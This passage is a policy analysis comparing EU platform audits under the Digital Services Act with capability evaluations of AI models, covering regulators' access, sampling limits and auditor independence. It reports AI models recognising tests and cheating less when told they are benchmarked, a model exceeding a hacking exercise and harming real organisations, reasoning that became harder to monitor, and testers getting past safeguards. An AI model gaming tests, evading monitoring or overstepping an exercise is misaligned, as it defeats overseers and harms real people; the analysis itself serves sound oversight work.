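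The Office is still deciding how the deepest form of testing should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider over an extended period. The questions include how long evaluators should stay, what a provider may refuse or redact, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers an earlier workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Office therefore seems to expect outsiders to do much of the testing.

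### Government testing in Britain and the United States

The UK and US governments were testing frontier models well before the EU could demand access to one. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency. The two bodies started as "safety" institutes in 2023 and 2024 and later changed their names.

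| | EU AI Office | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand access | Yes, since August 2026 | None when founded | None when founded |
| Power to act on a bad result | Fines and restrictions | Advice | Advice |
| Early funding for testing | About €9 million put to tender (2025) | £100 million for its predecessor (2023) | About $10 million (2024) |
| Published tests of models | None known | Yes | Yes |

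The funding figures cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

The two institutes have produced technical evidence that the platform audits mostly lacked. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. A year later, the UK institute reported on two years of tests covering more than 30 models. Its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. For requests about biological misuse, this took about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Policymakers can use such comparisons to see whether safeguards are improving, and a single company's report could not provide them.

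A government can sometimes test a model without anyone's permission, as the US center did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes their weights. Agents built on the most secure of these models were about 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were handling.

For models with secret weights, both institutes have depended on the company's consent. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic gave the UK institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith. But an experienced public institute with good testers could not examine an important model in time because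 the company did not let it. That is a strong argument for legal powers like those in Article 92, provided those powers apply before release.

### Capacity, pay and contractors

AI companies pay far more than governments for the few people who can test frontier models well. The UK institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but well below what a leading lab can offer. Its published work suggests that a public body can still hire good testers, perhaps because testers there can examine several companies' models, which no single company can offer. The EU could also increase its own budget, for instance by charging providers a fee like the one very large platforms pay for their supervision.

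A regulator can also hire outside experts, but this brings back some of the problems that in-house evaluation was supposed to avoid. Many experienced evaluators have worked for AI companies or hold contracts with them. The Commission may have hardly anyone left to appoint if it treats every contract from the past 12 months as disqualifying, but treating these contracts as minor would leave the independence test with little effect. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has evaluated models for it before, which could count against the people with the most relevant experience.

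Under Uuk's proposal, people could move straight from a provider to being evaluators until August 2028, as long as they cut their current ties. After that, any conflict of interest from the previous 12 months would disqualify them, and the Commission would also consider ties to the company under evaluation going back three years. This seems sensible while there are so few qualified people. But former employees might test their old company's models during the Office's first two years, when it is setting precedents. They would still have one advantage over a DSA auditor, because the company would not be paying them.

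### Testing case by case

The most serious limit of Article 92 as a substitute for audits is that the AI Office might never evaluate a model with a hidden flaw and complete documentation. A platform gets an audit every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but the AI Office has to decide to evaluate a model. If it relies on alerts and gaps in the paperwork, it will mostly investigate dangers that somebody has already noticed.

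Supporters can reply that the article permits regular testing, though it does not require it. The risk ground does not depend on an alert, so the Office could examine every new flagship model or pick models for spot checks. With random spot checks, a provider's chance of being tested at least once grows with each release. Suppose providers release 20 models with systemic risk a year and the Office has the staff to test four of them, chosen at random. Each model then has a 20% chance of a test. A provider that hid a weakness in five models would have a 1 − 0.8^5 chance, or about 67%, of having at least one of them tested.

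The Office would have to be willing to run such a programme year after year. Providers might argue that the words "in particular" imply a specific cause for concern, and every request for access has to state its reasons. The Office could also stop the programme without missing a deadline that a provider, member state or member of the public could point to. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier labs, which would replace occasional testing with a permanent presence, though the EU would first have to find the staff.

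### Political pressure and secrecy

A regulator may worry about its own government's priorities, much as an auditor may worry about losing a client. The European Commission polices AI companies but also promotes the European AI industry, and the two roles are closely connected. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes a meeting on 18 November that opened with remarks on an "AI Innovation Month" and included a presentation by the Commission's envoy for industrial AI on plans to get more companies using AI. The AI Office has to consult the same Board before it evaluates a model. The most capable models are also mostly American, so an order to take one off the market could lead to a trade dispute.

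Politicians can easily redirect a public tester, as they did with the British and American institutes in 2025. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name and changed its mission. Britain moved its institute's focus towards security and crime, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US commerce secretary presented the American change as a break with regulation. Both institutes went on testing models, so the damage was limited, but a minister could change what they looked for just by announcing it.

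The EU has some protection against this. Members of the scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, and officials would at least find it awkward to ignore a formal alert from them. The Office's powers are set out in legislation, which is much harder to change than an institute's mission statement. But neither safeguard can force the Commission to open an evaluation.

Secrecy makes this kind of pressure harder to detect. The DSA requires platforms to publish their audit reports, but the Commission has no duty to publish the results of an Article 92 evaluation or even to announce that one took place. If the Office says nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether it passed, failed or was never tested. Uuk recommended that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation did not include this. The Commission could still choose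 to publish summaries, which would take very little effort.

### Whose standard the regulator applies

Even a well-staffed and independent regulator needs a standard for judging evaluation results. Martino Lena argues that providers still partly define the key terms of the rules the AI Office is enforcing, including what counts as safe and how much testing is enough. DSA auditors similarly rely on platforms' own benchmarks.

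Martino Lena gives two examples from OpenAI's published safety report on its GPT-6 Astra model. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refused to help. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This assumption is cautious because, if wrong, it overstates the danger. A regulator with the model's weights would hardly need to make this assumption, because it could test a version that doesn't refuse.

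The other example is harder. OpenAI found that monitoring its model's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying good behaviour as the main safeguard. Testers from the AI Office could measure how much reliability had been lost, but someone would still have to decide how much loss is acceptable. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such judgements arise and require providers to explain what they chose at each one. The Office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. Unlike a private auditor, it has the legal standing to do so.

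## What a compliance audit and a capability evaluation can each show

The three positions differ first on whether the platform audits are a fair precedent. A sceptic can argue that they are not, because a DSA auditor checks whether YouTube did what the law requires, while an AI tester measures what a model can do. On that view, lawmakers can learn very little from a weak audit of a video site about how well anyone could test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

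This objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. DSA auditors do very similar work, so the record of platform audits is a good guide to how the Illinois audits might go. But DSA auditors rarely tried anything like the tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), so their record tells us little about that kind of testing.

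### How the two forms differ

| | Compliance audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's conduct over a period | A model, or a product built on it, at the time of the test |
| Standard | A legal duty or the company's own promise | A question about the model, sometimes with a danger threshold |
| Evidence | Documents, logs, interviews, samples of records, some tests | The model's answers and actions under test |
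| Output | A conclusion on each duty | A score, an example of dangerous behaviour, or a statement that testers found none |
| Typical false reassurance | The company followed a poor procedure | The tests did not draw out the danger |
| Typical false alarm | The company missed a formality, but the product is harmless | The result comes from a quirk of the test |

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction between "process audits" of a provider's governance and "technology-oriented audits" of the AI system itself. However, it uses "audit" alone to mean only the technology-oriented kind, and calls the combination "assurance". Two people who both want mandatory "AI audits" may therefore want different things.

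A process audit is evidence of a safe product only to the extent that good processes lead to safe products. Kim and colleagues take this link as a widely accepted premise and say that proving it would require long studies across many fields. Stripchat's case gives some reason for caution, since the platform got a perfect audit result and the Commission later issued preliminary findings that it had failed to keep children out.

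A capability evaluation tests the model directly, but only under the conditions of the test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways the results can mislead. A test lacks internal validity if its result is wrong even for the test setting, for example because it depends on how the testers phrased the questions. With too few samples, testers can also miss a real capability or exaggerate a small one. A test lacks external validity if its result is right for the test setting but doesn't hold outside it. The paper's example is Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The tests did not account for the fact that Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can cheaply retrain one to remove its safeguards.

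Lack of time makes both problems worse. Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A hurried tester may try only the obvious prompts and still truthfully report finding nothing.

Running a model can also reveal things that no document would. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had switched on internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The result shows what the model may do under those conditions,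 but not how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

### ChatGPT under both laws

OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon be subject to both kinds of check. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category that had until then contained only Google Search and Bing. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes the designation as a first for an AI chatbot. The DSA now covers the service, while the AI Act covers the general-purpose models that run it.

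It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the figure counts only people who use the search function. Many more use ChatGPT without searching.

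The designation decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one of these. Even if it isn't, they argue, Article 34 covers the model's design and use, from its training data to how it ranks its output, because these affect the information that millions of people receive. The Commission has said its investigative powers extend to any related system "where applicable".

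An auditor will have to decide which ChatGPT conversations the audit covers. An answer about the latest opinion polls is clearly in scope if ChatGPT searches the web for it. But an auditor who reads the designation narrowly could leave out a lonely teenager's hours-long conversation that never triggers a search, even though the DSA lists harm to minors and to mental well-being among its systemic risks.

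The public might not see the first audit report on ChatGPT until spring 2028. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the first audit period starts four months after a company receives notice of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. For ChatGPT, the period starts around the end of December 2026, so the report is due by about the end of 2027. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it. By the time it does, it will probably have replaced the models that ran ChatGPT at the start of the period.

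The table sets out what each instrument would probably reveal about ChatGPT, assuming that competent people do the work.

| Question | DSA audit | Evaluation of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI assess the risks before launching a major new search function? | Yes, from dated documents and approvals | No |
| Does the public archive of ads in ChatGPT contain every ad? | Yes, from a sample of ads shown | No |
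| Does ChatGPT favour some news publishers when it cites sources? | Only if the auditor runs or samples real searches | Only if testers use the full product, including search |
| Does it handle conversations about self-harm safely? | Partly, if chat is in scope and the auditor looks at conversations | Partly, if the tests resemble long real conversations |
| Could the model help an amateur make a biological weapon? | Very unlikely | Yes, if the testers are skilled and can get past its refusals |
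| Did OpenAI act on a worrying test result? | Yes, if OpenAI's account of its mitigations relies on that test | No |

An audit and an evaluation could both leave the question about news publishers unanswered. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI had listed media pluralism as a risk and linked it to a mitigation, as many auditors did for other platforms. A model evaluator might test the model without web access and so never see which publishers it cites. To answer the question, someone has to run realistic searches on the finished product and count the sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation also gives outside researchers a right to request data for this kind of study, so it doesn't have to be done by the auditor or the evaluator.

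### What a clean sample proves

Auditors and evaluators both draw conclusions from samples, and the same arithmetic limits both. Suppose ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

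(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* for all but small samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

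EY used a single test to check Facebook's confirmations of user reports. Because the same software sends every confirmation, one success is somewhat stronger evidence than the formula suggests, but it provides little evidence about reports sent in another language or through another form.

These limits are upper bounds on the failure rate, not estimates of it. After 60 clean tests the true rate may well be zero, but a rate just under 5% would also produce a clean result about one time in 20. Rarer problems are even easier to miss in a small sample. If the true failure rate is 1%, 60 tests have only a 45% chance of turning up at least one failure.

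A 0.1% failure rate may also be far too high for a service as large as ChatGPT. If each of its 159.1 million declared users in the EU asked one such question a month, about 159,000 answers a month would be bad. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

This is why evaluators looking for catastrophic risks usually try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, with expert prompts, extra tools and weakened safeguards, rather than sample ordinary questions. Twenty failed attacks by a skilled tester may be much more reassuring than 300 random questions, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how much more, because it assumes random sampling and the attacks weren't chosen at random. The strength of the result depends on the tester's skill and effort.

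Even with random samples, the rule holds only if the tests are independent. A tester might write 30 versions of each of ten scenarios. If the model reacts the same way to every version of a scenario, the 300 tests count as only ten, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose a model passes 300 tests, all of them single questions, but 10% of its real use is long conversations. The results give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for single questions but no bound on the rate for long conversations. In the worst case, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. Testing more single questions could not bring that figure below 10%.

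The European Commission's audit rules require an auditor to choose a sample that represents the audited period, to take account of personalisation and changes to the service, and to consider groups such as minors. The platform may not interfere with the choice, and the auditor must justify the sample size in the report. The rules also count a misleading test environment supplied by the platform as a misstatement. Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent binding rules on sampling, though careful ones would follow similar principles.

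### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently if it suspects a test, a problem that doesn't arise with a sample of Facebook's log files. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it chooses to behave, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

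In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test and is unpredictable otherwise. Out of 300 clean tests, only the 12 or so in which it did not consider this would then be evidence of its behaviour in real use. Twelve clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%.

The AISI result doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it concludes that it is being tested. A model can consider the possibility and decide that it probably isn't in a test, or conclude that it is and still behave as it would anywhere else. The figure also comes from one kind of test and doesn't show how often the same thought occurs in ordinary use. If the model considers the possibility just as often when helping real customers, its behaviour in tests may be a fairly good guide to its behaviour in use.

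Whether behaviour changes is therefore a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) starts from a measurement in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state and found that, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural tests, awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the report gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

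*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had real flaws, although it had looked unusually honest on tests designed to catch cheating. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. Developers ought to publish this kind of evidence even so, because it shows the size and direction of the effect.

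Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that found smaller effects. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models responded more cautiously to people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the effect harder to spot.

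Suspicion that a setting is simulated can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the hacking incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise and not real people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think the setting is simulated. This seems right, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could do the same outside a test. A failed test should therefore usually count for more than a passed one.

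Clean results are harder to interpret, even for the people who ran the tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would a better ability to recognise tests, and repeating the same tests would not settle the disagreement.

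OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), so ChatGPT's models probably can too. Models can recognize a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. A DSA auditor may be well placed to do this with ChatGPT, because the law gives auditors access to the data they need, including personal data. The auditor could draw a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, and check how the model behaved. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. This limit is serious for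 biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, but much less so for problems like bad medical advice, which would show up many times in ordinary use.

### Auditing the evaluations

Even without agreed standards for evaluations, an auditor can check whether a company carried out its evaluations honestly and acted on them, much as a financial auditor can check a mining company's accounts without digging for ore. For a new model, the auditor could ask:

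1. **Did the company fix its tests and danger thresholds in advance?** A company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can pass any test.
2. **Did it test the model it released?** The version, tools and safeguards should match, or the company should explain why the differences don't matter.
3. **Did it report everything?** The auditor can compare the published results with the logs and ask about any runs that are missing.
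4. **Did it look for test awareness?** It could run some tests with and without a clue that they are tests, as peralice did, and report the difference.
5. **Did the results change anything?** If a score crossed a threshold, the records should show who decided what to do, and when the company did it.

The rule of three works very well for some of these checks, because a log file doesn't change when an auditor opens it. If the auditor rescored 300 randomly chosen test runs and agreed with the company on all of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that the company had scored at most about 1% of all its runs wrongly. That would make it hard for a company to hide a bad result among thousands of good ones, though it would not show that the tests themselves were good.

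Documents alone probably won't be enough for an auditor. Chiodo says an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer who ran the tests can explain in a few minutes why the team dropped a set of runs, and a second engineer can confirm or contradict that explanation.

An auditor who found no fault on these points could still approve tests that measured the wrong things. Someone with technical expertise has to judge the tests themselves, either by running new ones, as auditors would even at the lowest AI Assurance Level, or by comparing them with an outside standard. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing EU group of independent researchers to write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. An auditor could then compare a company's tests with those standards instead of relying on the company's own.

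The July hacking exercise shows why both audits and evaluations are needed. AISI's testers allowed open internet access, which was standard in their hacking tests at the time, so an auditor checking beforehand whether they followed their own procedures would have passed them on that point. Only running the model showed that the procedure was dangerous. AISI has since stopped making internet access standard, and an auditor can check whether its testers follow the new rule.

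## Whether platform audits were weak because of their design or because the duties were vague

There are two main explanations for why auditors said so little of substance about systemic risk. One is that the duties were vague. Nobody had settled what "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation requires, so even a determined auditor had no clear standard to apply. The other is that the audits were badly designed. The rules let platforms supply the definitions, made most direct testing optional, and gave auditors little reason to challenge a client.

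The two explanations lead to different predictions. If vague duties were the problem, auditors should have been rigorous on precise duties, and they should become more rigorous on vague ones once the Commission publishes guidance. If audit design was the problem, auditors should have been lenient on precise duties too, and how lenient should depend on their incentives.

The overall figures seem to support the vagueness explanation, since most negative conclusions were on fairly concrete duties. Auditors mostly responded to vague duties by adding comments. In the second round, "positive with comments" was the most common conclusion on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, but made up only 15% of conclusions across all duties. KPMG takes the many comments on the risk duties as a sign that auditors need more guidance. That may be right, but KPMG is one of the auditors and would naturally prefer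 to blame the law.

### Platforms' own definitions

Articles 5 and 10 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation base the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. EY went further in its audit of Facebook. In its service agreement with Meta, which the rules require as an annex to the audit report, EY agreed not to give opinions on legal interpretation. The report makes Meta responsible for interpreting the law and defining ambiguous terms. EY's audit criteria mostly repeat the text of the DSA, followed by Meta's definition if it had one. Holznagel found no place where EY interpreted the DSA in substance or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) likewise makes X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks.

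The regulation makes it easy for a platform to pass with a poor benchmark. For example, a platform might decide that answering complaints within 30 days is "timely" and always meet that target. Under Recital 16, an auditor who thinks 30 days is far too long should still conclude "positive with comments", which means the platform passes and the auditor's main objection is recorded as a suggestion.

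Recital 24, by contrast, expects an auditor who checks the protection of minors to understand which measures are appropriate and proportionate for that service, and to assess whether its age checks work. An auditor can't do that without interpreting the law. The regulation is therefore ambiguous, but it is hard to reconcile with auditors refusing to interpret the law at all.

This problem arises only if the duty contains a vague word for the platform to define. For example, the DSA lists what an advertising repository must contain, which leaves little to interpret. But many duties that look precise include a word like "timely", "frequently" or "easily accessible". Even after platforms defined these words, auditors often couldn't test them. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), many first-round benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit.

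### Why auditors checked procedures

Most of the instructions on systemic risk in Articles 13 and 14 of the Delegated Regulation cover both how the platform did something and whether it did so appropriately. An auditor can answer the first question from documents and interviews, but needs an independent view of the risks to answer the second.

Holznagel thinks the many procedural details in these articles lead auditors to focus on the first part, though the second is equally compulsory. The minimum required work also favours the first part, because auditors must always evaluate how the platform's compliance officers did their jobs, while tests of the service itself are often optional.

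Requiring reasonable assurance probably made this worse. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, points out that there are few precedents for giving such assurance on qualitative corporate systems, even in environmental and social reporting, and that the Commission required it without setting benchmarks. An auditor can be highly confident that a risk register exists, but much less confident that a change to a recommender system reduced harm to teenagers. A firm that must be highly confident in everything it signs will therefore prefer to write about whether the register exists.

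Documents can also be wrong about how a service behaves. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that TikTok explains its recommendations would miss that some of the explanations are false.

### No opinion during an investigation

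The European Contact Group (ECG) is an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. According to Albert, its position paper advised auditors that in many cases they should give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. The four missing opinions on systemic risk in the first round were in line with this advice. KPMG found more than one disclaimer of opinion at nine of the 19 services, though not all of these were due to investigations.

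The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that they have not seen. BDO added that it did not have enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings against X, or of the benchmarks behind them. Albert thinks auditors also worry about liability, since they could face a professional or legal challenge if they gave a clear opinion that the Commission's findings later contradicted.

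Holznagel argues that the practice has no legal basis, because nothing in Article 37 of the DSA lets an auditor skip a duty under investigation. Holznagel also considers three defences that an auditor might try:

- **Confidentiality.** The platform can remove sensitive information from the public version of the report, so the auditor can still do the work.
- **Lack of cooperation.** EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully with its requests about the investigation.
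- **Self-incrimination.** Companies have very limited rights against incriminating themselves, and the auditors did not raise the issue.

The auditors have a better argument than these. Article 8(8) of the Delegated Regulation accepts that an auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, as long as the report explains why. But the explanation EY and BDO gave is fairly weak. Both had a right of access to the platform's data, staff and systems, and the missing evidence was evidence the Commission might have. An open investigation makes contrary evidence more likely, which is also a reason to look harder. Holznagel would treat such an investigation as grounds for reasonable doubt, which would make direct tests compulsory.

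The disclaimers are good evidence that the audits were weak because of their design, since auditors gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating, whether those duties were vague or specific. BDO gave no conclusion on ten of X's duties. Some are vague, such as mitigating systemic risk, but the ten also include keeping an advertising repository and telling people what happened to their reports. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including sending the reasons for content restrictions to the Commission's database, which is among the most concrete duties in the DSA.

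The audits were still weak partly because the duties were vague. BDO's complaint about missing benchmarks would be weaker if the Commission published the standard it was applying. The Commission could also have told auditors to stop withholding opinions, but according to Albert it had not formally addressed the practice by the end of the second round.

### Two auditors of X

The audits of X are the best test of the vagueness explanation because two firms, FTI and BDO, audited the company against the same duties a year apart. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) contains FTI's findings, and the table compares some of them with BDO's.

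| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider how the service's features affect risk (34(2)) | Not rigorous enough | No conclusion |
| Mitigate systemic risks (35(1)) | Measures ineffective | No conclusion |
| Protect minors (28(1)) | Controls insufficient | Favourable |
| Explain how recommendations work (27(1)) | Explanation unclear and incomplete | Favourable |
| Keep an advertising repository (39(1) and (2)) | Complies, but hard to search | No conclusion |

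X may have fixed some of these problems between the two audits, so BDO's favourable conclusions are not necessarily wrong. But FTI's audit shows that an auditor could reach critical conclusions on the vaguest duties in the DSA in the first year, without guidelines and while an investigation was open. FTI asked simple questions, such as whether X had measured if its mitigations worked and whether it had adapted them to its algorithms, and found that X had done neither.

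FTI was also stricter than EY about self-declared age, which Meta and X both used to identify minors. EY accepted this at Meta, but FTI objected that, without better age checks, X might be showing ads to minors.

According to Albert, X refused to act on FTI's recommendations about systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the duties mean, and the chance that FTI's findings would conflict with the Commission's decision. ECG members give much the same reasons for withholding opinions. X then replaced FTI with BDO, and Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to stay silent. That seems likely, but X may have had other reasons. A critical auditor doesn't always lose the client either, since Pornhub used FTI again after FTI reached a negative conclusion on protecting minors.

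If design explained everything, FTI should also have been sharp on precise duties. Its record is mixed on the three subjects for which the Commission later fined X:

- **Advertising repository:** FTI concluded that X complied. It noticed that the repository was impractical to use, but treated this as room for improvement.
- **Researchers' access:** FTI found X compliant after reviewing its internal processes, although the Commission had already made preliminary charges on this point, as a source quoted by Zornetta notes. FTI could have followed a researcher's application from start to finish.
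- **Verification badge:** The Commission's objection was that the badge deceives users. FTI criticised X for having no established process to find deceptive designs, but its summary does not criticise the badge itself.

Limited testing is a more likely cause of the misses than a vague standard or a timid auditor, because these duties were fairly precise and FTI was willing to criticise its client. FTI also reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence available in some areas.

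### How auditors handled precise duties

Transparency reports lend themselves to rigorous audits because an auditor can compare the published numbers with the platform's records. Zornetta's review of the first 19 audits found that auditors identified material inaccuracies at nearly every platform. But few auditors systematically compared the reports with the Commission's database, in which platforms record the reasons for each content restriction. The two sets of figures should agree, since they come from the same company and cover the same decisions, and an auditor can check this without a theory of systemic risk.

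The audits were less impressive on influencer marketing. Article 26(2) requires platforms to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial, and to make the declaration clear to other users. In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared how auditors tested this at eight social media platforms. All eight passed, but the auditors did very different amounts of work.

| Check | Audits that included it, out of eight |
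|---|---|
| Ask management how the platform handles disclosure | 8 |
| Find the disclosure tool in the interface | 7 |
| Check that the label is visible | 5 |
| Inspect the tool's code | 5 |
| Read the platform's policy on commercial content | 4 |
| Check the label's translation into EU languages | 2 |

Deloitte's sample for LinkedIn was a single video showing how to reach the tool. None of the EY reports gives a sample size. At Pinterest, EY described the labels on advertisers' posts but did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers, so it may have audited the wrong feature. EY noticed that people uploading videos through YouTube's mobile app could not use the tool as they could on a computer. It still passed YouTube, which agreed to fix the problem.

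X had no disclosure tool and expected users to add hashtags such as #ad. FTI accepted this, which is surprisingly lenient because the article requires the platform to give users a way to declare advertising. FTI also criticised X for not detecting undeclared advertising, which Annabell argues the article does not require, so an auditor can be both too lenient and too strict about the same duty.

Eight passes don't prove that the audits were weak, because the platforms might all have complied. Annabell's earlier research found the tools on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube too hard to find or see. However, Article 26(2) doesn't specify how visible a label must be or whether the tool must work on every device. Snapchat defined "unambiguous" as leaving no room for more than one interpretation, which does little to clarify the requirement. Article 26(2) is more precise than the duty to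 mitigate systemic risk, but it still leaves a lot for platforms to define.

Article 38 is similar. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. On Facebook and Instagram this setting was "non-sticky", meaning it did not stay on. Holznagel thinks EY overlooked this because the firm had not worked out what the article demands. The article doesn't literally require the setting to last, but users have little real choice if they have to keep selecting it. An auditor could have found the problem by changing the setting, closing the app and opening it again.

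FTI did better on this duty at X. It checked each recommender system and found that the one for conversations had no version without profiling until very recently. But a missing option is easier to spot than one that does not last, so the comparison somewhat favours FTI.

Auditors sometimes drew different conclusions from the same undisputed facts. During the first round of audits, the Commission had not yet published its list of bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms out of court. KPMG reports that Zalando's auditor gave no opinion on the related duty because it could not be tested. Other auditors treated similar duties as out of scope or gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could. A common rule for auditors would have prevented these differences, whereas clearer duties for platforms would not have.

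### After the guidelines on minors

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest to testing this question. They gave auditors a benchmark for a duty that had only required "appropriate and proportionate" measures. If vagueness was the main problem, audits of this duty should have become stronger.

Platforms changed what they write in their risk assessments. In the 2026 assessments that Scott and Jahangir reviewed, Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated", and Snapchat added new risks, including the recruitment of children into crime. These changes do not necessarily mean that children are safer, and in 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram.

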